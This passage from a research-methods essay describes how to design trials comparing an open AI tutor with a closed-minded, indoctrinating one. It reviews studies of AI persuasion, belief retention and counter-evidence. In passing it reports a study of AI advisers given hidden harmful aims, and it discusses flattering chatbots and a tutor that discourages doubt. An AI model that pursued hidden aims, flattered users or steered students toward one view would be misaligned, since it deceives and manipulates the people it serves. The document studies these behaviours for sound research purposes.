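Suppose both tutors teach that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and both mention that huge volcanic eruptions were happening in India at about the same time. The open tutor explains why some researchers think the eruptions contributed, says which parts of the asteroid theory are less certain, and welcomes a student's objections before answering them. The closing tutor says only cranks bring up the eruptions, states everything with equal certainty, and treats an objection as a sign that the student hasn't been listening. Both tutors need to mention the eruptions. If only the open tutor did, its students might respond better to later evidence about volcanoes simply because they knew more about the subject.

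Work on Socratic chatbots, which teach by asking questions, helps to specify the open tutor. One such chatbot, MAIKE, can ask six kinds of question: what a student means, what she is assuming, what her evidence is, how the matter looks from another point of view, what would follow if she were right, and whether the question itself is a good one. It is also instructed to summarise from time to time what the conversation has settled and what remains open. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a similar proposal for AI moral advisers, which would supply evidence, clarify concepts and point out inconsistencies and biases without deliberating in the user's place. Even a small feature may matter, since *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* found in an online experiment that users considered a decision from more perspectives when the chatbot's answers ended with a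 hint about what else to ask.

Asking questions does not make a tutor open, though. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), a Socratic tutor helped adults write equations for the dimensions of a fence, and its questions all led to one correct equation. That suits a problem with one right answer, but a closing tutor could use the same technique to lead students to one theory about the dinosaurs. Both tutors should therefore ask roughly the same number of questions, with the open tutor asking what a critic might say and the closing tutor asking which findings support the theory.

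Language models don't always follow instructions, so researchers also have to read the conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gave AI advisers a hidden harmful aim, a hidden benevolent aim or none, and had people check a sample of the chats to confirm that the advisers had pursued their assigned aims. In a tutor trial, the checkers should not know which tutor each transcript came from. They would record whether the tutor described rival views fairly, stated uncertainty and welcomed doubt.

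### Showing that both tutors teach equally well

A more open style may also teach better. Asher and colleagues gave 400 adults one of four kinds of feedback on their equations. Those with the Socratic tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations on questions like the ones they had practised. However, they spent 13.3 minutes on the session, while the others spent about 7. If a trial of openness allowed such gaps, researchers couldn't tell whether students revised their beliefs because of the tutor's attitude to doubt or because they understood more. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the length of the session and adjusting the tutors in small pilot studies until their students' scores match.

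A small trial can miss a large difference in scores, so failing to find one does not show that the tutors teach equally well. Favero and colleagues give this warning about their own study of 65 students. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is negligible. Researchers decide beforehand the largest difference they will count as negligible, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

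Northcutt and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare AI tutors with human ones. They gave each of 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor, or unrelated videos. Before and after, participants answered questions in the style of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Some took one version of the exam first and the rest took the other, so that a harder second version would not be mistaken for a failure to learn. After adjusting for scores before the session, the AI tutors' students gained 0.58 percentage points less than the human tutors' students, with an interval from −2.18 to 1.03. This interval fell within the equivalence margin of 4.09 points either way, or a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two kinds of tutoring counted as equivalent. On the verbal questions alone, the data did not establish equivalence.

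### True, false and contested claims

A trial needs both true and false claims to distinguish good judgement from blanket trust or distrust of the tutor. If every claim were true, a student who believed everything the tutor wrote would always be right, as would a student who rejected everything if every claim were false. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, avoided both problems by showing people equal numbers of real and fake news items. Over a month, their 67 participants judged items more accurately while an AI helped them, but by week 4 their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3% from its starting level. The decline was clearest on fake items, so a test with only real items would have understated it.

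Whether a claim is true also limits how researchers can challenge it later. Strong evidence against a true claim is misleading, so researchers have to invent it or select it unfairly. They can use real research to challenge a false claim, such as that goldfish forget everything within seconds. Contested claims, such as that banning phones in schools improves learning, have honest evidence on both sides and are closest to the cases that worry critics of indoctrination. But people often already have views on them, which leaves the tutor less room to change what they believe.

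False claims are also the hardest to teach openly. A tutor that fairly describes the case against a false claim may convince few students of it, while the closing tutor convinces many, and this difference complicates the later analysis.

### The schedule

The table shows one possible schedule, with two weeks between the lesson and the challenge.

| Stage | Day | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
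| Baseline | 1 | Take a knowledge test and rate their belief in the claim, along with several claims that no tutor will mention |
| Interaction | 1 | Spend 15 minutes with a tutor, the text or the unrelated chat |
| Immediate test | 1 | Take a second version of the knowledge test and rate the claims again |
| Delayed test | 15 | Take a third version without AI help and rate the claims again |
| Challenge | 15 | Read strong or weak evidence against the claim, as chance decides |
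| Final rating | 15 | Rate the claims once more and say how far they trust the source of the evidence |

The delayed rating is the "before" figure for calculating b, so it should come just before the challenge. Challenging people on day 1 would spoil the delayed test, which would then measure the combined effects of the lesson and the challenge. Some extra participants should give the final rating without reading any evidence, to reveal any regression to the mean.

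Tests taken at home also need safeguards against participants using a chatbot to answer. Asher and colleagues excluded ten people whose keystrokes suggested they had done so.

### *Just the Facts* as a model

Even if a trial finds that the closing tutor's students are less open, it won't show which part of the tutor's behaviour was responsible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, offer the best model for finding out. They already knew that conversations with an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find the cause.

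Participants each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it. An AI restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI and rated the sentence again. In the first study, 1,290 American adults talked to GPT-4 under one of eight conditions.

| Condition | What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
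|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | The instructions presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
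| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. Its AI still told participants that the theory was false, so removing the evidence and arguments appears to account for most of the drop in persuasion. The Overt condition tested whether the original effect depended on participants thinking the AI was neutral, and telling them otherwise made little difference. In the usual procedure, people list their evidence just before the first rating, which might raise that rating or expose gaps in their thinking. The Belief-First Rating condition asked for the rating first, and the result was much the same.

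A second study, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, added an unrelated chat as a control. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Regression to the mean therefore explains little of the effect. Most of the effect doesn't require a conversation, which is a good reason to include a static text in a trial of tutors.

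The first study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. It might therefore have missed a weakening of as much as 6 points from announcing the AI's intent. The No Facts condition also changed more than one thing, because the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy when it couldn't use evidence. Similarly, if researchers forbid a tutor to mention uncertainty, it may give extra arguments for the claim instead.

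Costello and colleagues detected the change by having a language model rate the AI's messages on 16 persuasion strategies, such as telling stories and encouraging empathy. In a separate analysis, language models extracted and sorted the factual claims in each conversation. The No Facts AI made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. Researchers could count claims the same way to check that two tutors teach the same facts. They could then build versions of the open tutor that each lack one feature. One version, for example, could describe rival views fairly and state uncertainty but discourage doubt.

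*Just the Facts* measured how far beliefs moved towards the AI's position. It did not challenge the new beliefs afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI left them open to revision.

### The selection trap

Testing openness only in students who came to believe what the tutor taught can make two equally open groups look different, because the tutors may have convinced different kinds of people.

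Suppose each tutor has 100 students, half of them flexible and half stubborn. A challenge lowers a flexible student's rating by 30 points and a stubborn student's by 10, whichever tutor they had, so neither tutor affects openness. The open tutor convinces 45 flexible students and 15 stubborn ones. The closing tutor pushes harder and convinces 45 of each. Among the students they convinced, the average fall is 25 points for the open tutor and 20 for the closing tutor. The closing tutor appears to have made students less open, but the difference arises only because it convinced more stubborn students. This can happen even when both tutors' students get equal marks, because students can learn the case for a claim without accepting it.

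Adjusting for students' ratings after the lesson doesn't solve the problem either. A stubborn student who reaches 80 with the closing tutor might have stayed at 50 with the open one, so students with the same rating but different tutors may still differ in how stubborn they are.

Researchers can choose participants by what they believed before the lesson, since the tutors cannot have affected those beliefs. Costello and colleagues did this by analysing only people whose belief started at 50 or above. A tutor trial could recruit people who already lean towards a claim, have both tutors teach the case for it, and keep everyone who qualified in the analysis, whatever they believed afterwards.

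Randomly assigning strong or weak evidence also lets researchers calculate b without selecting students by, or adjusting for, their beliefs after the lesson. Within each tutor's group, those who read strong evidence and those who read weak evidence had similar beliefs beforehand. Any difference between their average final log-odds therefore comes from the evidence, and dividing it by the difference in ln(LR) gives b. Suppose the strong evidence has an LR of 1/10 and the weak evidence an LR of 2/3, so their ln(LR) values differ by 1.90. If a group's average log-odds are 1.14 lower after the strong evidence than after the weak evidence, b is 1.14 ÷ 1.90 = 0.6. A group of people like Maya, who give way equally to any objection, would score 0 despite changing their minds a great deal. Their large response to the weak evidence would distinguish them from people who never change their minds.

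This comparison still includes students who never accepted the claim, for whom the counter-evidence supports what they already think. People in Hill's experiment gave much more weight to signals that agreed with them. If the open tutor convinced fewer students, its students could look more open for that reason alone. The best protection is to choose claims that nearly everyone accepts from either tutor, and to report how many accepted them.

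When acceptance differs anyway, researchers can calculate how much the selection could have biased the result, using a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. It assumes that anyone the open tutor convinced would also have believed the closing tutor. In the example, this means the open tutor would not have convinced 30 of the closing tutor's 90 believers. Nobody knows which 30, so researchers do the calculation twice, first without the 30 who moved least and then without the 30 who moved most. The average fall among the remaining 60 is 25 points in the first case and 15 in the second. They therefore moved between 0 and 10 points less than the open tutor's believers. Because that range includes zero, the trial has not shown that the closing tutor made students' beliefs harder to revise.

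### How many people

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve. For a difference of d standard deviations between two arms, the number needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small, requires 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people per arm. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 16 points, this difference is 3.2 points.

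To separate openness from credulity, the trial has to compare how much more each tutor's students respond to strong evidence than to weak. Suppose the open tutor's students fall by 20 points after strong evidence and 5 after weak, a gap of 15. The closing tutor's students fall by 15 and 3.2, a gap of 11.8. The gaps differ by 3.2 points, again 0.2 standard deviations. This difference is calculated from four averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Each group then needs 784 people, or 3,136 in all. If 30% drop out, researchers have to recruit 3,136 ÷ 0.7 = 4,480 people for the two tutors, plus more for the text and the unrelated chat.

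Researchers can halve the total number of participants by giving everyone a strong challenge on one topic and a weak challenge on another. They would then need about 784 people per tutor even if each person's two responses were uncorrelated, and fewer if the responses were positively correlated. The first challenge may change how people respond to the second, so researchers should randomize the order.

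If the tutors really are equal, the equivalence test for learning needs about 428 people per tutor to have the same 80% chance of showing that their students' average scores differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises this to about 1,700.

### Dropout, demand effects and debriefing

Dropout can bring back the selection problem that random assignment removed. If the closing tutor irritates its most stubborn students and they don't return on day 15, the tutor will look better than it is. In an earlier conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, about 78% of participants came back after 12 days, at almost the same rate in the AI and control arms. Dropout was less even within a single session of their second study in *Just the Facts*, where 5.1% left during the full conversation and 0.8% left in the single-message condition.

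Costello and colleagues checked whether dropout mattered by assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind. The full conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat. That assumption is cautious when researchers want to show persuasion, but in a trial of openness it counts every missing person as closed-minded. If the open tutor loses more students, the assumption alone will make it look worse. Researchers should therefore also repeat the analysis assuming the opposite, that missing people responded fully to the evidence, and check whether the conclusion holds.

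Demand effects arise when participants guess what researchers hope to find and act accordingly. The risk is high here because the open tutor tells its students that changing one's mind is admirable. Some may later lower their ratings of a claim to look reasonable, even though they believe it as much as before. The Overt condition in *Just the Facts* is only partly reassuring, because participants were told the AI's aim but not what the researchers hoped to find.

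Weak evidence can serve as a check, because people who want to look open-minded will probably give way to it too. Presenting the challenge as a separate study, with a different name and design, makes the connection harder to guess. Shen and colleagues began their study with distractor questions to limit both this kind of compliance and priming, in which earlier questions influence later answers.

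Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Asher and colleagues preregistered the prediction that Socratic tutoring would bring no benefit, which makes their finding of a benefit more convincing. A tutor trial should specify in advance the main measure of openness, the margin within which learning counts as equal, and the rules for handling ratings of 0 and 100, exclusions, and dropouts.

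At the end of the trial, researchers owe an explanation to participants who learned a false claim or heard that only cranks doubt a true one. Shen and colleagues fully debriefed their participants about the advisers' hidden aims. Over a two-week trial, people may go on believing something untrue, and those who drop out will miss a debriefing at the end. The false claims should therefore be harmless, and researchers should send the correction to everyone who started. The debriefing is strong evidence against the false claim, and the closing tutor's students may resist it, so one more rating afterwards would show who still needs a fuller explanation.

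## Measuring how long a changed belief lasts

A tutor can make a new belief resistant to revision only if students keep that belief. If they have returned to their old view by the delayed test on day 15, there is little of the new belief left to challenge, however firmly they held it right after the lesson. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the tutor's effect remains. Good teaching should also have lasting effects, so a lasting effect is not by itself a sign of indoctrination.

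### The retention ratio

The retention ratio is the effect on belief at follow-up divided by the effect straight after the interaction. A ratio of 1 means that the whole effect is still there, and 0.4 means that 40% of it is. "Effect" here means the average change since baseline among people who had the tutor, minus the average change in a control group:

retention ratio = (tutor group's change at follow-up − control group's change at follow-up) ÷ (tutor group's change straight after − control group's change straight after)

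The control group matters because beliefs drift even without teaching. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. They randomly assigned each person to have a three-round conversation with an AI that argued against the myth they believed most strongly, read a textbook-style passage about that myth, or, as a control, chat with the AI about something unrelated. The table gives the average belief in the myth among people who answered every survey.

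| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The AI tutor's students were 38.9 points below their starting belief immediately after the conversation and 34.1 points below it two months later. The control group, which had learned nothing about the myth, had fallen by 3.7 points immediately after its chat and by 13.7 points two months later. Subtracting the control group's falls leaves an effect of 35.2 points immediately after the conversation and 20.4 points two months later, a retention ratio of 0.58. Ignoring the control group would give a ratio of 0.88 and overstate how much of the effect lasted.

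Regression to the mean probably explains much of the drift, because each person's target was the statement they had rated highest out of 16. Many participants could probably remember the rating they had just given straight after the chat, but two months later they had to judge the statement afresh.

The immediate and later effects in the ratio should both be calculated from the people who return. Suppose a tutor moves half its students by 30 points and half by 10, an average of 20, and no belief changes afterwards in either the tutor group or the control group. If half of the students who moved 30 points fail to return and everyone else does, the average among those who return is 16.7. Dividing that by 20 gives 0.83, as if the effect had faded. The students who returned also averaged 16.7 straight after the lesson, so their ratio is correctly 1, though it doesn't measure whether the change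 lasted in the students who dropped out.

The ratio can be very uncertain even in a fairly large trial. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 400 people talk to an AI, half of them in a conversation meant to make them more aware that their beliefs might be wrong. Two weeks later the retention ratio was 1.02, and Mahjabin and Baten detected no decay. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the effect runs from a loss of about half to a gain of about half.

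The retention ratio also depends on the scale. If a belief rises from 50% to 95% and later settles at 80%, two-thirds of the gain remains in percentage points (30 of 45) but less than half remains in log-odds (1.39 of 2.94). Follow-up studies usually measure change in percentage points, so researchers who calculate b in log-odds should report the retention ratio both ways.

### What follow-ups have found

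An early result suggested that the effects of talking to an AI might hardly fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group. Average belief did not detectably change over the next ten days or two months, and the interval for the two-month change was only about 2.3 points either way. After Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September 2026, their summary counts 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still reports a fall of about 20% that remained two months later.

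Changes in political opinions have faded faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. In the first of their three experiments, they followed up after a month with people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained from one chat and 42% from another. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on separate experiments about elections, reports that roughly one-third of the effect remained after a month.

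Nobody has established why the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted. One possible reason is that few people regularly hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, whereas people who change their minds about a tax or a candidate soon hear the other side again. It may also have helped that the AI responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Because retention differs this much between topics, researchers can fairly compare two tutors' retention ratios only if both taught the same claim.

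*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. Three of its experiments set AI systems against human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on questions of British policy. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In a fourth experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI tried to persuade them than when canvassers did. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

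After the conversations, 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that opinions formed by talking to an AI fade more slowly. The interval around the AI's remaining 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original effect. The humans' interval includes zero and also reaches about 26%. There is stronger evidence that the AI's effect was still detectable and still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

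The two Hackenburg studies together suggest that fading slows over time. If opinions lost 60% of their remaining change every month, only about 0.01% of the original change would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it supports scheduling more than one follow-up. Reports of "lasting" change often cover only a short period. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, followed 47 people for about two weeks and calls for studies over months or years.

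Corbett and Tangen's trial is the closest to a comparison of tutors, because it included a text on the same myth. Ten days after the lesson, belief in the myth was 12.2 points lower among the AI's students than among the readers. After two months the gap was 8.1 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 17.3, so the AI's advantage was no longer reliable. This was largely because the interval had widened, since the gap had been only slightly larger, at 9.8 points, straight after the lesson. Corbett and Tangen nevertheless describe the two groups as converging. The retention ratio at two months was 0.47 for the readers and 0.58 for the AI's students, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial of this size.

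An effect can also persist in beliefs that nobody discussed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with people who believed a conspiracy theory. One took place days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 participants, and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. In both, talking to an AI lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

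The follow-ups asked about other events, so they give no retention ratio for the original beliefs. By the follow-up two months after the first experiment, there had been a second apparent attempt on Trump's life. Participants who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth about the second. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but after adjusting for who had returned, the drop was 2.3 points and could have been chance.

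The same study also followed individuals, using a regression:

later belief = c · (belief straight after) + d · (belief before) + constant

The weight c estimates the share of a person's change that carries over to the later measure. Suppose two people start at 80, and one finishes the conversation at 80 and the other at 60. If c is 0.12, the second should be 2.4 points lower on the later measure. The estimates were 12% for the church shooting and 19% for the other popular theories. The amount each person changed was not randomly assigned, so a trait that affects both the rating at the end of the conversation and the later one could produce the same pattern.

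These results are a reason for a trial of tutors to repeat the ratings of claims that neither tutor mentioned. Students might forget what the closing tutor taught them about dinosaurs but still believe that critics are cranks.

### Why good teaching lasts too

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offers an influential explanation of why some changed opinions last. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments and relate them to what they already know, a process called elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise or charm. For example, one person who hears a Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform might consult tax lawyers and recalculate her own taxes under the new rules, while another might agree because the Secretary seems credible. Which route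 people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to examine the arguments.

In earlier research, Petty and Cacioppo found that changes made by the central route appeared to last longer. Their model also holds that such changes predict behaviour and resist counter-persuasion better. Someone who weighs each argument returns repeatedly to her existing knowledge, which rehearses the belief and connects it to others. She can then recall her reasons more easily when somebody attacks the belief. She may also remember having thought hard, which makes her more confident.

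Durability is an unreliable sign of indoctrination, because good teaching should also produce lasting beliefs. An open tutor that gets students to examine the evidence for the asteroid theory should leave them with a belief that lasts. They should also resist bad arguments against it, because they know enough to see what is wrong with them. A test that counted lasting or resistant beliefs as closed would penalise the better tutor. The lasting effect may even be greater openness. In Mahjabin and Baten's study, a conversation increased people's stated willingness to revise their beliefs, and the increase showed no detectable decay.

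The beliefs of the closing tutor's students could either fade or last. If the students believed the tutor because it sounded confident, the model predicts that their beliefs will fade. But elaboration can also be biased. A student who spends the lesson thinking up answers to critics is thinking hard, though only in defense of her belief, and that belief may last as long as those of the open tutor's students. The stock rebuttals that Callan and Arena describe could have this effect.

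Researchers also can't use how long a change lasts to infer the route that produced it. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. If people had less chance to examine what the AI wrote, its effect should have faded faster than the debaters'. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this, but their intervals are too wide to rule it out.

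A message full of facts can also persuade readers who don't think carefully about them. Petty and Cacioppo include the number of arguments among the possible peripheral cues, as when a reader is impressed that an advertisement lists twenty reasons but doesn't consider any of them. Corbett and Tangen similarly suggest that conversation may have made the AI's corrections feel clear and easy to follow, and therefore true, without participants thinking deeply about them.

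Persistence is still worth measuring because it shows how serious an effect is. If the closing tutor's effect on a belief is gone after three months, the tutor has done little lasting harm to that belief, though it may have left a wider distrust of critics. A small retention ratio, like a low average b, can hide differences between people. A ratio of 0.14 could mean that one person in seven kept the whole change and the rest kept none. Follow-ups can also show whether people still believe a claim after forgetting why they believed it.

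### Asking for the belief and its reasons separately

A rating of 80 at follow-up doesn't show whether the student remembers the evidence or only the conclusion. Corbett and Tangen's follow-ups included only the survey of myths, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up on policies repeated three ratings. The AI in the first two policy experiments made an average of about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but the ratings cannot show whether people remembered any of them ten months later.

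A reasons-recall test would fill this gap. At the delayed test, before any challenge, students first rate the claim from 0 to 100. They then write down their reasons for thinking it true or false, without notes or AI help. The rating comes first so that searching for reasons cannot affect it. Next, students see ten pieces of evidence, five from the lesson and five plausible ones that were not in it, and pick out those they remember. Their score is the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones, which corrects for guessing. This second part identifies students who recognise evidence they couldn't recall unaided.

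Scorers who don't know which tutor a student had then sort the written answers. One student might cite the worldwide layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Another might write that the AI told her so, and a third might write nothing. The control group should answer the same questions, because some people already know about the iridium. A randomly chosen half of each group should also list their reasons right after the lesson, to show whether they ever learned them. Asking everyone would spoil the delayed test, since recalling something makes it easier to remember later.

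Suppose each tutor has 100 students, and 70 of them still believe the claim two weeks later.

| At follow-up | Open tutor | Closing tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim and gives a relevant reason | 50 | 25 |
| Believes the claim and gives no relevant reason | 20 | 45 |
| No longer believes it but remembers a reason for it | 15 | 5 |
| No longer believes it and remembers no reason | 15 | 25 |

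If the same number of students believed the claim right after each lesson, the two tutors would have equal retention. But 45 of the closing tutor's students hold the belief and can't give a reason for it, compared with 20 of the open tutor's. The comparison should include all 100 students in each group, because looking only at those who still believe the claim would bring back the selection trap.

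People can forget the reasons for a belief without being closed-minded. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't describe a single study, and they are right to trust what they once learned from a good source. But forgetting the reasons can keep them from seeing when new information bears on the belief. If geologists found a serious error in the iridium measurements, a student who had forgotten about iridium would not see why the error mattered. Siegel's idea of an evidential style of belief suggests asking for the rating again after the student has tried to give her reasons. If she finds that she has none and drops from 85 to 70, she is treating the belief as something that needs support. If she stays at 85, she may be stubborn, or she may be reasonably relying on her memory that the lesson was convincing.

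Good recall doesn't show that a belief is open to revision, so researchers should also ask for the best reason on the other side. If a student can give five reasons to think an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and none to think volcanoes did, the counter-evidence challenge can show whether she would revise her belief once she was told the case for volcanoes.

### One conversation or many

Most of these trials tested one conversation, or one per issue, while a real tutor may see the same student every week for a year. Small effects can build up if each new session arrives before the last one has faded. In the simplest model, every conversation adds the same number of points, e, and a fixed share of the total, r, survives until the next. The effect measured straight after each conversation then climbs towards:

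e ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of that survives for a month, the total gain from monthly conversations levels off at about 17 points. Keeping 40% over a month means keeping about 80% each week, so the gain from weekly conversations would level off at about 50 points. Real beliefs would probably move less, because later sessions repeat earlier arguments and a rating cannot go above 100. Repetition might also increase the share that survives by strengthening memory. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

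Repetition could also make a belief last without improving the reasons for it. Petty and Cacioppo allow that the peripheral route can produce enduring attitudes if people meet the cue often enough, and they give advertising as an example of constant reminders. A tutor that mentions every week that the asteroid question is settled might have the same effect. DiPaolo and Simpson list excessive repetition as a suspect practice.

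Trust in the source may grow too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. Students who trust their tutor more each week have better grounds for believing it if it has been accurate, but if it has only been pleasant, they may come to discount its critics without good reason. Harm can also build up, such as the decline in unaided judgement that Rani and colleagues found over four weeks.

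Some studies already use repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model every time. After each session, participants rated how much of their original conviction remained and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. These ratings can show how a person changes over a month, but every participant talked to an AI, so there is no control group to show how much opinions would have drifted without the conversations. How much people say they have changed may also differ from how much their ratings of a claim change.

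*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a design that a trial of tutors could borrow. Researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI at all. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and about 84% completed all 12. The study measured outcomes related to personal advice and relationships, not beliefs that the AI had taught.

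To adapt this design, researchers could give some students one session with the open or closing tutor and others six weekly sessions, with matching numbers of unrelated chats for the control groups. All six sessions should cover the same facts as the single one, or extra teaching would explain any difference. Researchers would use the rating after the last session as the starting point for the retention ratio and follow up two weeks and three months later. At each follow-up, they should also ask whether participants have discussed the topic with any other AI since that session, because a student who has asked a chatbot about the dinosaurs every week at home has effectively had more than one session.

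## Challenging the belief with later counter-evidence

Students may still rate a claim at 80 in a follow-up, but that rating doesn't show whether they would give the claim up for a good reason. To find out, researchers have to present counter-evidence and record how far the belief moves. The update coefficient, b, is this movement as a share of the movement Bayes' rule prescribes. The result depends on how strong the evidence is, who presents it and when. Researchers also need to include a weak challenge alongside the strong one, to detect credulity.

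### Writing and pretesting the challenges

Suppose both tutors taught that banning phones in schools improves learning, and most students accepted it. The strong challenge could be a magazine article about a trial in which 120 randomly chosen schools banned phones, another 120 did not, and exam results did not differ. The weak challenge could be an article about one school where results slipped in the year after a ban. Both articles should conclude that bans don't work, and should have the same tone, length and magazine, so that only the quality of the evidence differs. The weak article still has to read like a sincere objection, since even a credulous student may dismiss an absurd one.

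Researchers then need to have people other than the students rate how strong the articles are, because the tutors may have affected how the students judge evidence. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, first tested their challenge, a speech against the death penalty, on 11 listeners who supported it. The listeners rated the speech on eight nine-point scales, such as weak to strong, and the average was 7.2. They also rated the speaker's credibility at 6.2 out of 7. With so few listeners, the average for the speech could be off by about a point either way, so a trial of tutors would need more raters. Those raters should also hold the belief under attack, as these listeners did, because people tend to find more fault with arguments against their own views.

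A high rating shows that people find an argument persuasive, but not how far it should change their beliefs. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) assesses the well-known strong and weak arguments from Petty and Cacioppo's persuasion research, both by the standards of good argument and by readers' reactions. For a trial of tutors, researchers could ask independent experts how probable the phone trial's result would be if bans improved learning and if they did not. Answers of 8% and 80%, respectively, would give a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1/10.

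### Delivering the challenge and recording the response

The article should arrive after a delay, such as the two weeks in the earlier schedule, and come from a source other than an AI. A student's response to a chatbot's challenge might reflect how much she trusts chatbots. A live chatbot would also challenge some students harder than others. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either discussed a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or read a fixed statement. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance shifted towards theirs. A chatbot might therefore give the most stubborn students the mildest objections.

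After the article, students answer a simple question about it, such as how the trial chose its schools. Researchers should report the answers but keep everyone in the main analysis. A tutor that makes students less open to revising their beliefs may also lead them to skim anything critics write, and excluding the skimmers would hide that effect.

Students next rate their belief and only then, as in the reasons-recall test, write down whatever went through their minds as they read. They also rate the strength of the evidence and their trust in the magazine. The request for thoughts should be neutral, because asking for objections would encourage students to resist.

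Cameron and colleagues collected thoughts this way from about 30 people who heard the death penalty speech, and sorted them by type. 88% wrote at least one thought that supported their own view without answering the speech, 50% wrote a counterargument and 9% attacked the speaker. Nobody wrote that nothing could change their mind, although such thoughts may matter. In the main experiment, 72 students heard the speech and then copied out prepared statements, supposedly as handwriting samples. Those who copied statements that nothing could change their mind shifted by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.4 points for those who copied neutral sentences. Copying ready-made counterarguments made no clear difference, perhaps because it kept people from thinking of their own. Each group had only about 12 students, but the results suggest asking students directly whether anything they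 could read would change their mind, since they may not volunteer it.

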